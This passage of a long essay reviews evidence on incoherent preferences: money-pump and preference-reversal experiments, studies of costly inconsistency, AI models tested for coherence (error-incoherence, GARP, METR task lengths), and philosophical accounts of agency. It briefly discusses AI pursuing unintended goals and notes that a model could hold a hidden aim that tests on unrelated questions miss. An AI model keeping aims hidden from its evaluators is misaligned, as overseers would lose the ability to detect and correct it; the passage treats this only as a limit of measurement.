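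The pressure she describes can act through the agent itself, through whoever designs or selects it, or through competition from more coherent rivals. She doesn't claim to know how strong it is, and hundreds of thousands of years have evidently not been enough to make humans coherent. She is also unsure whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. The job candidate's preferences support two opposite verdicts on her dealings with the dean. The candidate made three trades that she considered improvements, but she also lost $60 for nothing. For her to have reason to reform, something has to make the second verdict count for more. In practice it often does, since the Ohio students who had endorsed transitivity and then saw that their choices violated it changed those choices about two-thirds of the time.

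Reform can also fail to remove an inconsistency. Grace describes a creature that stops preferring oranges to pears and ranks them equally, but still has a cycle of preferences over fruit. Before the repair, a trader could charge it for three of the four swaps in the cycle. Afterwards he could charge for two, so the creature loses less each time round but is no harder to exploit. Grace suspects that unhelpful repairs like this are rarer than helpful ones. Some agents might feel no pressure to reform at all. She imagines a machine that tidies a house using a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It may do the job reliably, but it will never detect or fix a conflict unless some of those responses lead it to examine itself.

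### The search for real money pumps

Arkes and colleagues looked for people who had actually lost money to a money pump. They first searched for articles about money pumps or Dutch books (sets of bets that are sure to lose) that also mentioned transitivity. Among 107 articles, they found no demonstration of anyone being continually exploited through cyclic choices between three or more options. The search would also have picked up articles that only discuss the idea, so this is weaker evidence than the number suggests. Finding no demonstration may mean that people resist money pumps or that few researchers have tried to build one.

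Preference reversals provided more evidence, because several experimenters had traded against people who showed such reversals. Take the woman who would sell the P bet, which has good odds, for $3 and the $ bet, which has a large prize, for $5, but would rather play the P bet. If her prices are what the bets are worth to her, a trader can sell her the $ bet for $5, trade her the P bet for it, and then buy the P bet back for $3. She ends up with no bet and $2 less, and the trader can start again.

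Of the 1,036 articles on preference reversals that Arkes and colleagues found, only four tested whether reversals cost people anything. Joyce Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien ran the first of these experiments in 1985 and Chu and Chu another in 1990. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren followed in 2003, and Cherry and Shogren in 2007. The table gives the results of the first three:

| Experiment | Reversals before trading | Reversals after trading |
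|---|---|---|
| Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien | Already infrequent | No less frequent, but each cost 39% less on average |
| Chu and Chu, at most two trades | 39 | 5 |
| Chu and Chu, no limit on trades | 55 | 1, after three trades |
| Cherry, Crocker and Shogren | 33% of choices | About half as many after three rounds, under 5% after nine |

In the 2007 experiment, reversals disappeared after three rounds in all but 2 of the 54 participants. So a trader can make money from inconsistent people, but not for long. A trader who took $2 for every reversal in the 2003 experiment would earn about 66 cents per choice at the start and less than 10 cents after the ninth round.

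In the 1985 study, people kept contradicting themselves but lost less money. They could do this by bringing their prices closer together, an improvement that a count of contradictions would not show. For example, someone who lowers her price for the $ bet from $5 to $4.22 while asking $3 for the P bet still has a reversal, but it costs her $1.22 instead of $2.

Arkes and colleagues treat these experiments as evidence that incoherence does little lasting harm, since people quickly learn to avoid the losses. But people learned because they were losing money, so the experiments are also some of the best evidence that exploitation pushes people towards coherence, as Grace's argument would predict. The fall in reversals during trading doesn't show how far the improvement goes. The participants may have come to see what the bets were worth to them, or they may only have worked out which prices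 this trader could exploit. Chen and colleagues found that people's consistency in an experiment was a poor guide to their consistency in a supermarket, so it would be unwise to assume that the lesson carries over.

The rest of the search found even less evidence that inconsistency harms people. None of the 200 publications on choices that change when someone adds an irrelevant option showed that these changes left people worse off. Hundreds of experiments have studied framing, but the only hint of harm came from negotiation studies in which the wording affected how many deals business students reached. Their deals sometimes counted towards a course grade. Even in these studies, describing the stakes as losses led to fewer agreements but sometimes to higher combined profits.

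In October 2011 one of the three psychologists also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, sicker or less accurate. The replies contained ten studies, and the psychologists thought only one deserved a closer look. In that study, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson found that people placed imaginary bets as if two things were more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman had found much the same in 1983 with real payoffs. Arkes and colleagues gave these two studies limited weight because neither tested whether the mistake would survive arbitrage. That seems too strict, because someone who bets on rain and wind when she could have bet just on rain for the same prize lowers her chance of winning, whether or not anyone trades with her afterwards.

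They do acknowledge that there may be costs despite the lack of evidence for them. Many researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, and others may have looked for them, found nothing and been unable to publish.

### Inconsistent people who did no worse

A few studies have compared consistent and inconsistent people directly. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2010), in *Does consistency predict accuracy of beliefs?*, surveyed people at the 2006 meeting of the American Economic Association about the PSA test for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's beliefs were consistent with Bayes' rule. For example, someone might believe that 5% of men have the cancer, that the test detects 80% of cases and that it gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy men. Out of 1,000 men, 40 with cancer and 95 without it would then test positive, so a positive result should mean about a 30% chance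 of cancer. Someone who believes all three figures but puts the chance at 70% is inconsistent.

The economists with inconsistent beliefs tended to be more accurate than average, and the consistent ones were substantially less accurate. Arkes and colleagues, citing a later version of the study, report no correlation between consistency and accuracy among 125 academics, and say that the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. This is good evidence that coherent beliefs can be wrong, at least on this subject, but much weaker evidence that incoherence is harmless. Berg and colleagues looked for economic losses from inconsistent beliefs and found none, but they also found that social influences predicted who took the test, while beliefs about the risks of cancer didn't. If people's beliefs didn't affect what they did, contradictions between those beliefs could hardly have caused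 losses.

Nathan Berg, the first author of that survey, also worked with Eckel and Johnson on a 2011 experiment in which more than 800 people answered 72 problems. According to Arkes and colleagues, participants who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who didn't. This remained true after the economists controlled for attitudes to risk, household income and success at school.

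Higher earnings are a doubtful measure of whether people did well by their own standards. A cautious woman who always takes $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 earns $40 each time. Another woman, equally cautious but erratic, takes the gamble half the time and averages $45. She earns more because her mistakes happen to push her towards the riskier option, but by her own standards she is worse off whenever she gambles. Controlling for attitudes to risk should in principle solve this problem, but it is hard to measure how cautious someone is from inconsistent answers. The result does count against the idea that inconsistent people always end up poorer, but it doesn't show whether they would have been better off being consistent.

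### Losses without a trader

The studies of British cardholders with two cards and of American employees who chose dominated health plans, both published after the review, provide better evidence of costs than anything in it. The cardholders could have saved £65 a year on average. The review's searches for terms such as "money pump" and "preference reversal" would have missed research like this even if it had existed at the time. The link between consistency and wealth among Dutch households is weaker evidence, because consistency may not be the cause of the wealth.

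The man with two cards pays extra interest every month and gets nothing for it. He doesn't fit Arkes and colleagues' description of a money pump, because nobody leads him through a cycle of three options, but the company that issued the more expensive card still profits, and it doesn't need to know why he pays. A business that wants to profit from inconsistent customers can sell one overpriced product to people who won't compare it with the alternatives. That is far easier than the dean's scheme. The dean has to discover a cycle and then make a series of offers without the candidate noticing that she is being offered her old contract again.

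Noise in people's choices makes the dean's job even harder. If a customer wavers between two gambles, the dean can't rely on her to accept the next exchange, and she is unlikely to pay much for it because she hardly cares which gamble she has. He could make more money from large, predictable inconsistencies, but people would also have the most reason to correct those, if they could see what they were losing.

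Participants in the trading experiments could see themselves losing money within minutes to a trader in front of them, and most soon stopped contradicting themselves. A cardholder's £65 loss is spread over a year of statements from two companies, and he would have to compare them to find it. British cardholders did no better as they got used to a new card. If most losses from inconsistency are this small and hard to notice, that would help explain why people remain so incoherent despite the pressure Grace describes.

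## Intelligence and coherence compared in people, organisations and AI models

People are the most intelligent animals known, yet they pay more than they need to, break their plans and leave conflicts they know about unresolved. In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that the more intelligent something is, the less coherently it tends to behave. He based this partly on the contrast he saw between people's intelligence and their inconsistency. He was responding to a common worry that advanced AI would single-mindedly pursue a goal nobody intended. If he is right, very capable AI systems are more likely to blunder than to do that.

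### Ranking sixty entities

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes a small survey that Sohl-Dickstein ran to test the idea. Four people listed 60 entities, made up of well-known AI models, non-human organisms, famous people and human institutions. Five people then ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The raters had backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning and did not know what he expected to find.

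Within each category, the more intelligent one group of raters considered an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to consider it. The relation was less clear across categories. At the same level of intelligence, raters thought AI models were far less coherent than living creatures.

Eleven people's impressions are weak evidence, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged. The raters broadly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. They may have been answering different questions, because he had described coherence to them in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A sea anemone catches food and closes up when something pokes it, so a simple goal explains almost everything it does. A woman with a job, two children and a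 place in a choir is much harder to sum up, so she would rank below the anemone on the first description. But she may never work against herself, which would put her level with it on the third.

Sohl-Dickstein also warned that people may call behaviour incoherent because they don't understand it. Crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, but people can follow fewer of a crow's reasons. This mistake could produce the survey's result even if intelligence had no effect on coherence. The bird whose sensible feeding plan looked like a cycle is a similar case.

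Even if the survey is right, less coherent creatures aren't necessarily less effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that effectiveness is roughly ability multiplied by the share of it that someone applies coherently. For example, a person with 100 units of ability who applies 60% of it coherently would get 60 units of useful work done, while someone with 50 units who applies 90% would get 45.

### How much of a model's error is random

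Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, then looked for something they could measure. They gave AI models the same question at least 30 times and split the models' errors into two parts. Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average:

error = bias² + variance.

They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

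error-incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. Write each answer as a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and measure its error by adding up the squared differences from the correct list, (1, 0, 0, 0). A right answer then has an error of 0 and a wrong one an error of 2. The table shows four models that each answer the question ten times:

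| Answers | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The third model's average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so its bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2², or 0.48, and the remaining 0.72 is variance. The fourth model is by far the most accurate and also has the highest error-incoherence, because the measure describes what kind of errors a model makes and ignores how many. Accurate models don't always score high, though. A model that always gets nine questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to a tenth scores 0% over the ten. (Hägele and colleagues' main results use a measure of error based on logarithms, but squared differences gave a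 similar picture.)

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since models reason for longer on harder questions, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but variance made up more of their error. Instructing a model to spend longer on a question had a much smaller effect, slightly reducing variance's share of the error for every model except Sonnet 4.

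Larger models made fewer errors, but whether their error-incoherence also fell depended on how hard the questions were. Within the Qwen3 family, it fell with size on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

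Averaging several answers made o4-mini's errors less random. The average of E independent answers has the same bias as a single answer but 1/E of the variance. If the third model in the table averages four answers, its variance falls from 0.72 to 0.18 while its bias² stays at 0.48, so its error-incoherence falls from 60% to 27%. Averaging is therefore a coherence mechanism that reduces noise but does not correct consistent mistakes. It works poorly for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

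Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. They did the research in the summer of 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all the ones they tested.

### Random errors and incoherent goals

Critics objected in early 2026 that scattered errors and incoherent goals are different things. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias² of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of 99.9%, even though it rarely failed. A broken model that gave the same answer to everything would score 0%. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so the measure can even penalise a perfect player, whose moves vary from game to game in pursuit of one aim.

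The main finding may also have a more ordinary explanation. Harder tasks cause more slips, but there is no obvious reason for them to make a model pursue a wrong goal more often. If bias² stays at 0.1 while variance rises from 0.1 to 0.3, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75% even though the model's goals haven't changed. Comparing attempts at the same question partly answers this objection. But a long chain of reasoning can make more of the options look plausible than a short chain does, so the variation in answers could come from the question rather than from any tendency of the model to become less coherent as it reasons.

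Another critic suggested that models often lose track of an instruction after thousands of words of other work. Such a model would be like someone who forgets to post a letter. Her forgetting doesn't show that she no longer wants it to arrive. An experimenter could easily test this suggestion by repeating the instruction just before the model acts and seeing whether the error disappears.

Critics also thought the paper had overstated the effect of size, because in most of the comparisons larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' or about the same. They doubted that the bowl experiment was relevant, because a small model that misses the lowest point may be unable to find it.

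The researchers accepted some of this criticism. They agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion, adopted the narrower term "error-incoherence" and apologised for a hastily written summary. In the revised version, Hägele and colleagues describe the effect of model size as inconsistent and acknowledge that their method can measure little about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. But they still maintained that longer reasoning was linked to scattered errors. They also argued that a model which consistently pursued an outcome nobody wanted would show up as bias, and that trends in existing systems are a better guide to future ones than thought experiments.

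Their first argument works only if the unwanted goal could affect the answers on the test. A model could have a hidden aim that didn't affect its answers to chemistry questions. The study is good evidence that these models' failures were often erratic, particularly after long reasoning. It is much weaker evidence about whether their preferences fit together, because a model can pursue a single aim erratically, and its preferences can be cyclic even if it answers the same way every time.

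### Putting AI models through the tests for people

Researchers can examine a model's preferences more directly by treating it like a participant in a choice experiment. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews this work and describes a 2023 study in which Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong gave GPT-3.5 budget decisions about risk, time, sharing and food. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in all four areas on the efficiency index for GARP, the test economists use on shoppers. The Dutch participants averaged 0.881. But GPT-3.5 faced a fairly small number of budgets with only two goods each, and a test with more budgets and goods might have revealed more contradictions.

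These high scores depend on the setting. Andrews reports that in a study by Wen, telling a model to act as, say, a biotechnology expert substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. He also reports that Chadwick and co-authors built money pumps that worked against language models. He recommends testing one role at a time, since it isn't clear that a model's answers as a weather forecaster and as an economist should be consistent with each other. People have less excuse for inconsistency between roles, because a woman who is cautious with money as a parent and reckless with it as an investor draws on the same bank account in both.

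Wording affects models too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that several models' investment choices were coherent about risk and return but also responded to economically irrelevant features of the question. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models complied better with transitivity and three other rules of expected utility theory when they reasoned before answering. When the researchers told a small reasoning model to act as if it were afraid, it turned down nearly every gamble, including very favourable ones, but its compliance with the rules fell only modestly. So a model can be fairly consistent within each mood and still make opposite choices when a sentence in the prompt changes its mood.

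Researchers disagree about whether larger models have more coherent values. Mazeika and co-authors argued in 2025 that they do, because one utility function fitted the larger models' choices between pairs of outcomes quite well. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a stricter test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, such as from slight relief of a disease to a complete cure. They then had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A model that prefers slight relief to some other outcome, and a cure to slight relief, should also prefer the cure to that other outcome. So as the versions improve, the model should never choose them less often.

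On average, the 16 model configurations passed this test in only 59.5% of cases. They knew which versions were better, since they picked the better of two versions from the same set 97% of the time. Size made no consistent difference, but reasoning before answering usually helped:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest of the three) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
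| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The pass rates make the models look less coherent than they are. Each case has seven versions, and a dip at any of the six steps upwards counts as a failure. If each step had an independent 8% chance of a dip, only about 61% of cases would pass. Ajayi and colleagues checked for this and found that choices generally moved in the right direction.

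They argue that random imprecision can't explain the failures, because failures were much more common for outcomes about religion and personal freedom than for outcomes about saving lives and species. They suspect that the models reproduce disagreements in their training texts. That is plausible, but the options about religion and personal freedom may also have been closer in value, and the Los Angeles students wavered most when options were close in value. The models gave nearly the same answer in every repetition, but this doesn't show strong preferences, because the researchers had used a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer each time.

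The pass rate for moral choices was similar. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas each. In 36 of the 60 cases (60%), the choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. GPT-5.2 did best, passing on 10 of its 12 sets.

The tests given to people and models differ too much to show that the two are about equally coherent. Pass rates also depend heavily on how many chances there are to fail. Few people in the experiment with three assets were perfectly consistent over all 50 budgets, but their choices were close enough to consistent that assuming consistency was useful in forecasting them. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) trained a forecasting model on artificial consumers who never violated GARP, and it became substantially better at predicting these people's choices.

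### Success on long tasks

AI models' incoherence hasn't stopped them from completing long pieces of work. The evaluation group METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that, in METR's original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, and that the update added tasks that would take people far longer.

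The lengths are uncertain because they depend on how quickly METR's human testers worked. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and estimated that a systematic error in the human times could move the results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimate of 10 hours could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The rate of improvement was much less sensitive to such errors.

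Suppose a model working on these tasks has the same chance of making a fatal mistake that it never corrects in each hour's worth of work. To have an even chance of finishing a task that takes a person 24 hours, or three working days, it must avoid such a mistake in each hour with probability 0.5^(1/24), or about 97.2%. For a one-hour task, 50% is enough. So a model that can finish long tasks must make few serious mistakes or correct most of them, and its later steps must be consistent with its earlier ones. For example, a program won't run if the model renames a function in one file but keeps using the old name in another.

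This is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' results. If a model attempts the same task many times and passes half the time, its average error is 0.5, counting a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. Bias² and variance each contribute 0.25, so half the error is random however long the task is. We also can't tell from METR's estimates whether a model passes each long task half the time, or passes half of the tasks every time and fails the rest every time. In the second case, its errors would be entirely consistent.

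Success on long tasks is evidence of coherence *within* a task, where the model has a fixed aim and often some way of checking its progress. A failed software test reveals a conflict between two parts of a program, so tests partly serve as a coherence mechanism. Models do less well without such checks. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they scored to be useful, and that models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. The checks may explain part of this difference, but good judgement is also harder to train because nobody can mark it automatically.

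Success on long tasks doesn't show that a model makes consistent trade-offs between different tasks. It could finish a long programming job and still rank outcomes about religion inconsistently. People disagree about whether harder tasks would eventually force it to become coherent more generally.

### Applying these results to people

The skilled people whose completion times METR used to measure task length also finished long tasks, but nobody checked whether they were consistent in other choices, such as how they repaid their credit cards. Their success shows that people can work coherently on one long project, but not how they do it or whether they would achieve more if their other choices were equally consistent.

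These comparisons also do not establish that intelligence makes people incoherent. The survey recorded a few researchers' opinions of some famous people and did not examine anyone's choices. The study of Chinese supermarket customers did examine choices, and it found no clear link between intelligence scores and consistency.

Error-incoherence is hard to apply to most of the human inconsistency that economists study, because it requires a correct answer. An examiner could use it to find out whether a student's arithmetic mistakes are random or systematic. But when a woman wavers between a job in Leeds and one in Cork, an observer has no correct answer to compare her average choice with.

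The axiom tests don't need correct answers, so researchers can use them on both people and models. But a model choosing between two investments has no rent to pay and isn't hungry or tired. Reasoning before answering made most of the models more consistent, but thinking for longer may not do the same for people. Most of the Los Angeles students who switched between gambles said they had done it on purpose.

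## Does agency need a mechanism that enforces coherence?

Someone who can finish a week-long programming job may still divide her credit card payments badly, so success at difficult work doesn't settle whether agents need to be coherent. That question combines four claims, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the rest. The first is that nothing counts as an agent without some coherence. The second is that an incoherent agent can exist but won't achieve much. The third is that agents need a particular mechanism to keep them coherent, such as a habit of reviewing their choices. The fourth is that capable agents come under pressure to become more coherent, whether they need to or not.

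### Making sense of what someone does

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument that agents must be largely coherent. He thought nobody can work out another person's beliefs or desires one at a time. Suppose someone offers a man an apple and a pear, and he points to the apple. Anyone who concludes that he has chosen the apple assumes he meant to point at it, believes it is an apple, and is pointing in order to choose. If nothing else he said or did fitted those assumptions, we would have no basis for saying he had chosen anything.

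Davidson compared this with measuring length. If one rod seemed longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, nobody could assign lengths to them. People would sooner doubt the measurements, or decide the rods were bending, than accept the result. He thought an observer who seemed to have found cyclic preferences would be in a similar but less extreme position.

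Davidson had looked for cyclic preferences earlier, as an experimental psychologist. With Merrill Carlsmith, he asked people to choose between every pair in a small set of options and repeat the choices over several sessions, with no feedback and no payment until the end. Some early choices formed cycles, but after six sessions everyone was almost perfectly consistent. When Davidson treated the option a person chose most often in each pair as the one they really preferred, almost no inconsistency remained.

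Davidson took this to show how easily an observer can find a consistent pattern in someone's choices. It may also show that answering the questions helps people make up their minds. The cycles of only fast choices that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found much later are harder to explain away. Yet the people who made those choices were easy to understand, because each choice on its own had an obvious reason.

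This doesn't refute Davidson, because he required only a large degree of consistency. Even the Dutch participants whose investment choices looked random presumably knew that points were worth money and that they had to pick a spot on the line. An observer could recognise their choices as inconsistent only because much of what they thought and did made sense.

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, uses a Sherlock Holmes story to examine how much coherence an agent needs. Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire". The opponent runs to the photograph. Holmes could predict this from what his opponent wanted and believed. Suppose having beliefs and desires required perfect rationality, so that people always did everything that made sense given their beliefs and desires. Anyone who was ever careless or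 forgetful would then have no beliefs, and Holmes would have had no basis for his prediction. But if having beliefs required no rationality at all, his opponent would have been as likely to water the plants as to save the photograph.

Cherniak's own standard lies in between. An agent has to attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that would serve its desires according to its beliefs. It must also avoid enough of the unsuitable ones, since a creature that moved at random would eventually do something to suit any set of desires. And it has to draw some useful conclusions. A creature that never put two beliefs together wouldn't leave its home below a dam, even if it believed that it was raining and that rain would break the dam. Perfection is out of reach for any finite creature, even, Cherniak adds, for one that could use the whole galaxy to think with until the end of the universe.

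"Some" is vague, but this is a far lower standard than having a utility function. The job candidate with cyclic preferences meets it easily, because each exchange with the dean got her a contract she preferred to the one she gave up.

Agency may also come in degrees. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe it as a profile of seven capacities: representing the world, pursuing goals, estimating what actions are worth, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this independently. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef, so they see little reason to deny that it is a simple agent. Consistent preferences aren't on their list, although a creature could hardly pursue a goal that changed every minute.

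### Acting against one's own judgement

Akrasia is a harder case for Davidson, because the conflict is between what someone does and what she thinks best as she does it. R. M. Hare held that this never happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), he thought that judging that one ought to do something involves telling oneself to do it, and that nobody sincerely accepts such a command without obeying it if she can. On his view, apparent cases of akrasia must involve people who can't help themselves, or who are only repeating what others think they ought to do. J. L. Austin gave an example that fits neither description. He imagined taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner that had one for each guest. He doesn't lose control or snatch at the dish, and people often give in to temptation just as calmly.

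Davidson was certain that akratic actions happen, but he also accepted two principles that seem to rule them out:

1. If someone wants to do A more than B, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do A if she intentionally does either of them.
2. If someone judges that A would be better than B, then she wants to do A more than B.

Together these imply that a woman who thinks going to bed would be better than watching another episode, and believes she can do either, will never choose the episode.

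His solution distinguishes two judgements. The conditional judgement is that, in the light of everything the woman has considered, going to bed is better. The unconditional judgement is that going to bed is better, without that qualification. Similarly, a detective can think that all the evidence he has seen points to the colonel without yet concluding that the colonel did it. Davidson's second principle applies only to unconditional judgements, so the woman can judge conditionally that going to bed is better, fail to draw the unconditional conclusion, and watch the episode without violating either principle.

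She hasn't contradicted herself, but she has broken what Davidson called the principle of continence, which is to do whatever one judges best given all the available relevant reasons. She has a reason to watch the episode, since she will enjoy it, but no reason to act on it against her better judgement, so she can't fully make sense of her own behaviour. Her desire causes her decision but doesn't justify it. Davidson made coherence a condition of agency, but he also allowed for conflicts like this within a single mind. *Davidson on Actions*, a dissertation on his theory, describes how he explained them by treating the mind as partitioned.

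Michael Bratman raised a difficulty for this account with the example of Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam answers that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Davidson has to say that Sam hasn't really concluded that abstaining is best, though the only reason to think so is the theory itself. On Davidson's account, Sam even judges unconditionally that drinking is better. Tenenbaum notes that many philosophers reject this claim.

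If Sam is possible, what people judge best can differ from what they most want. The philosopher Alfred Mele points out that a reward close at hand can attract someone more strongly than she thinks it deserves, much as in present bias. Critics worry that this makes the desire an alien force, so that Sam is no longer acting freely. The Würzburg study of everyday desires is some evidence against that. When people tried to resist a desire they rated as irresistible, they acted on it only about 26% of the time, which suggests that even desires this strong are hardly compulsions.

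Davidson also thought that akrasia was always irrational. Nomy Arpaly disagrees, and gives the example of Emily, who has always believed that she should get a doctorate in chemistry. Emily is increasingly restless and sad, and her talents don't suit the work, but she discounts her feelings whenever she reviews the decision. One day she quits on impulse, against her own judgement. Arpaly thinks quitting is the rational thing to do because it fits most of what Emily believes and wants, even though Emily can't explain it. Alison McIntyre made a similar case about Huckleberry Finn, who doesn't turn in his friend Jim, an escaped slave, even though he believes he ought to.

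The usual reply is that people who ignore their own conclusions are reasoning badly, however well things turn out. McIntyre later moved towards this view. *Notes to Weakness of Will* (Stroud and Svirsky, 2019) says she implicitly criticised her earlier self for considering only what people had most reason to do and neglecting how they reason.

Both sides can be right, since Emily reasons badly but still does what she has most reason to do. A mechanism that made her follow her judgement every time would have kept her in the laboratory, so removing a conflict helps only if the better side wins. Her case doesn't show how often impulses are wiser than judgements, and the smokers in the Philippines who put down a deposit and then failed to quit were probably not all doing what they had most reason to do.

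### One body and one life

Christine Korsgaard bases her argument for unity on the need to act. Derek Parfit had argued that no deep fact makes someone the same person from one year to the next. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard replies that people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent. One reason is that each person has only one body. If the two halves of someone's brain favored different actions and sent the limbs conflicting signals, neither action would get done until the conflict was resolved. Another is that people making a decision think of themselves as choosing between their desires, for reasons they accept as their own, rather than waiting to see which desire is strongest.

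The argument also applies over time. Careers and friendships take years, so whoever occupies a body today needs the cooperation of whoever occupies it later. Korsgaard compares a person to a state, which exists when people who share a territory adopt a way of settling their conflicts and making decisions together.

Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, goes further, holding that people make themselves into unified agents by deliberating and choosing. In her view, what someone does is her own action only if it comes from her as a whole, not from some force at work inside her. Korsgaard contrasts this with David Hume's picture, in which reason and passion fight for control.

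This seems to imply that Sam isn't acting when he pours another glass, since part of him objects. But as Garnett describes her view, anyone trying to act is thereby *trying* to conform to the principles of practical reason, and people can try and fail. On that answer, Sam can still count as an agent, but agents can be much less unified than they are trying to be.

It is also unclear how much unity a single body requires. A person can't turn left and right at the same moment, but the taxi rider could still buy time at £90 an hour on Monday and sell it at £5 on Tuesday. Korsgaard's argument is stronger for long projects, because a person who reversed her decision every day would make no progress. So it gives people a strong reason to be coherent within a project, but a much weaker one to make the same trade-offs everywhere.

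### Plans for people with limited time

Bratman, who came up with the example of Sam, also developed a theory of planning that explains how people can be coherent within their projects without ranking everything they might do. On this theory, an intention is more than a strong desire. It commits a person to a partial plan, which she fills in later, and she normally treats the decision as settled in the meantime.

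Suppose a woman decides on Monday to take the early train to Leeds on Thursday. She now needs to buy a ticket, and she can turn down a breakfast in Cork that day without comparing it to the trip, because she can't do both. Her friends in Leeds can also make plans that depend on hers. Without the plan, she would have to weigh her options again every time she thought about Thursday, and her answer might change with her mood.

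Planning enforces a modest kind of coherence. A person's plans have to be compatible with one another and with her beliefs, and they have to include the steps they need, but they don't have to fit a single utility function. These limited requirements are practical to check. Ten plans for the week make 45 pairs, compared with about 4.5 million pairs among 3,000 beliefs. Three plans can conflict even when any two are compatible, for example if she can afford only two of them, but ten plans contain only 120 sets of three.

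Plans also have to be fairly stable to be useful, and the studies of intentions suggest that many aren't. But those studies mostly concern health behaviour such as exercise, and people may be much better at keeping to plans such as catching a train.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that consistency matters in itself. If the woman has promised to be in both Leeds and Cork at nine on Thursday, she needs to change her plans because one of them will fail and leave somebody waiting. Kolodny sees no further reason for her to be consistent. Dropping either trip would make her consistent, but her reasons for each help her decide which to drop. Similarly, someone who believes both that a shop is open and that it is shut has gone wrong because she lacks good enough evidence for at least one of those beliefs.

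Several of the findings about people fit this view. Among the economists surveyed about prostate cancer, those with consistent beliefs were less accurate. Someone in the Dutch experiment who put every point in the blue account would have been perfectly consistent while needlessly giving up money. But a coherence mechanism can be worth having even if Kolodny is right, because people often can't see directly which of their plans or beliefs is mistaken. A conflict shows them that at least one is, even though the harm comes from the mistake and not from the conflict.

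Kukla (1991) argues that rationality requires people to remove incoherence among their beliefs once they know about it, but that there is no good argument that they must search for it. If the same holds for choices, the man with two credit cards may be entirely rational until someone shows him his mistake. He will still pay an extra £22.50 in interest, so being rational in this sense doesn't guarantee that he does well. A few minutes of checking would have been worthwhile, though he couldn't have known that beforehand.

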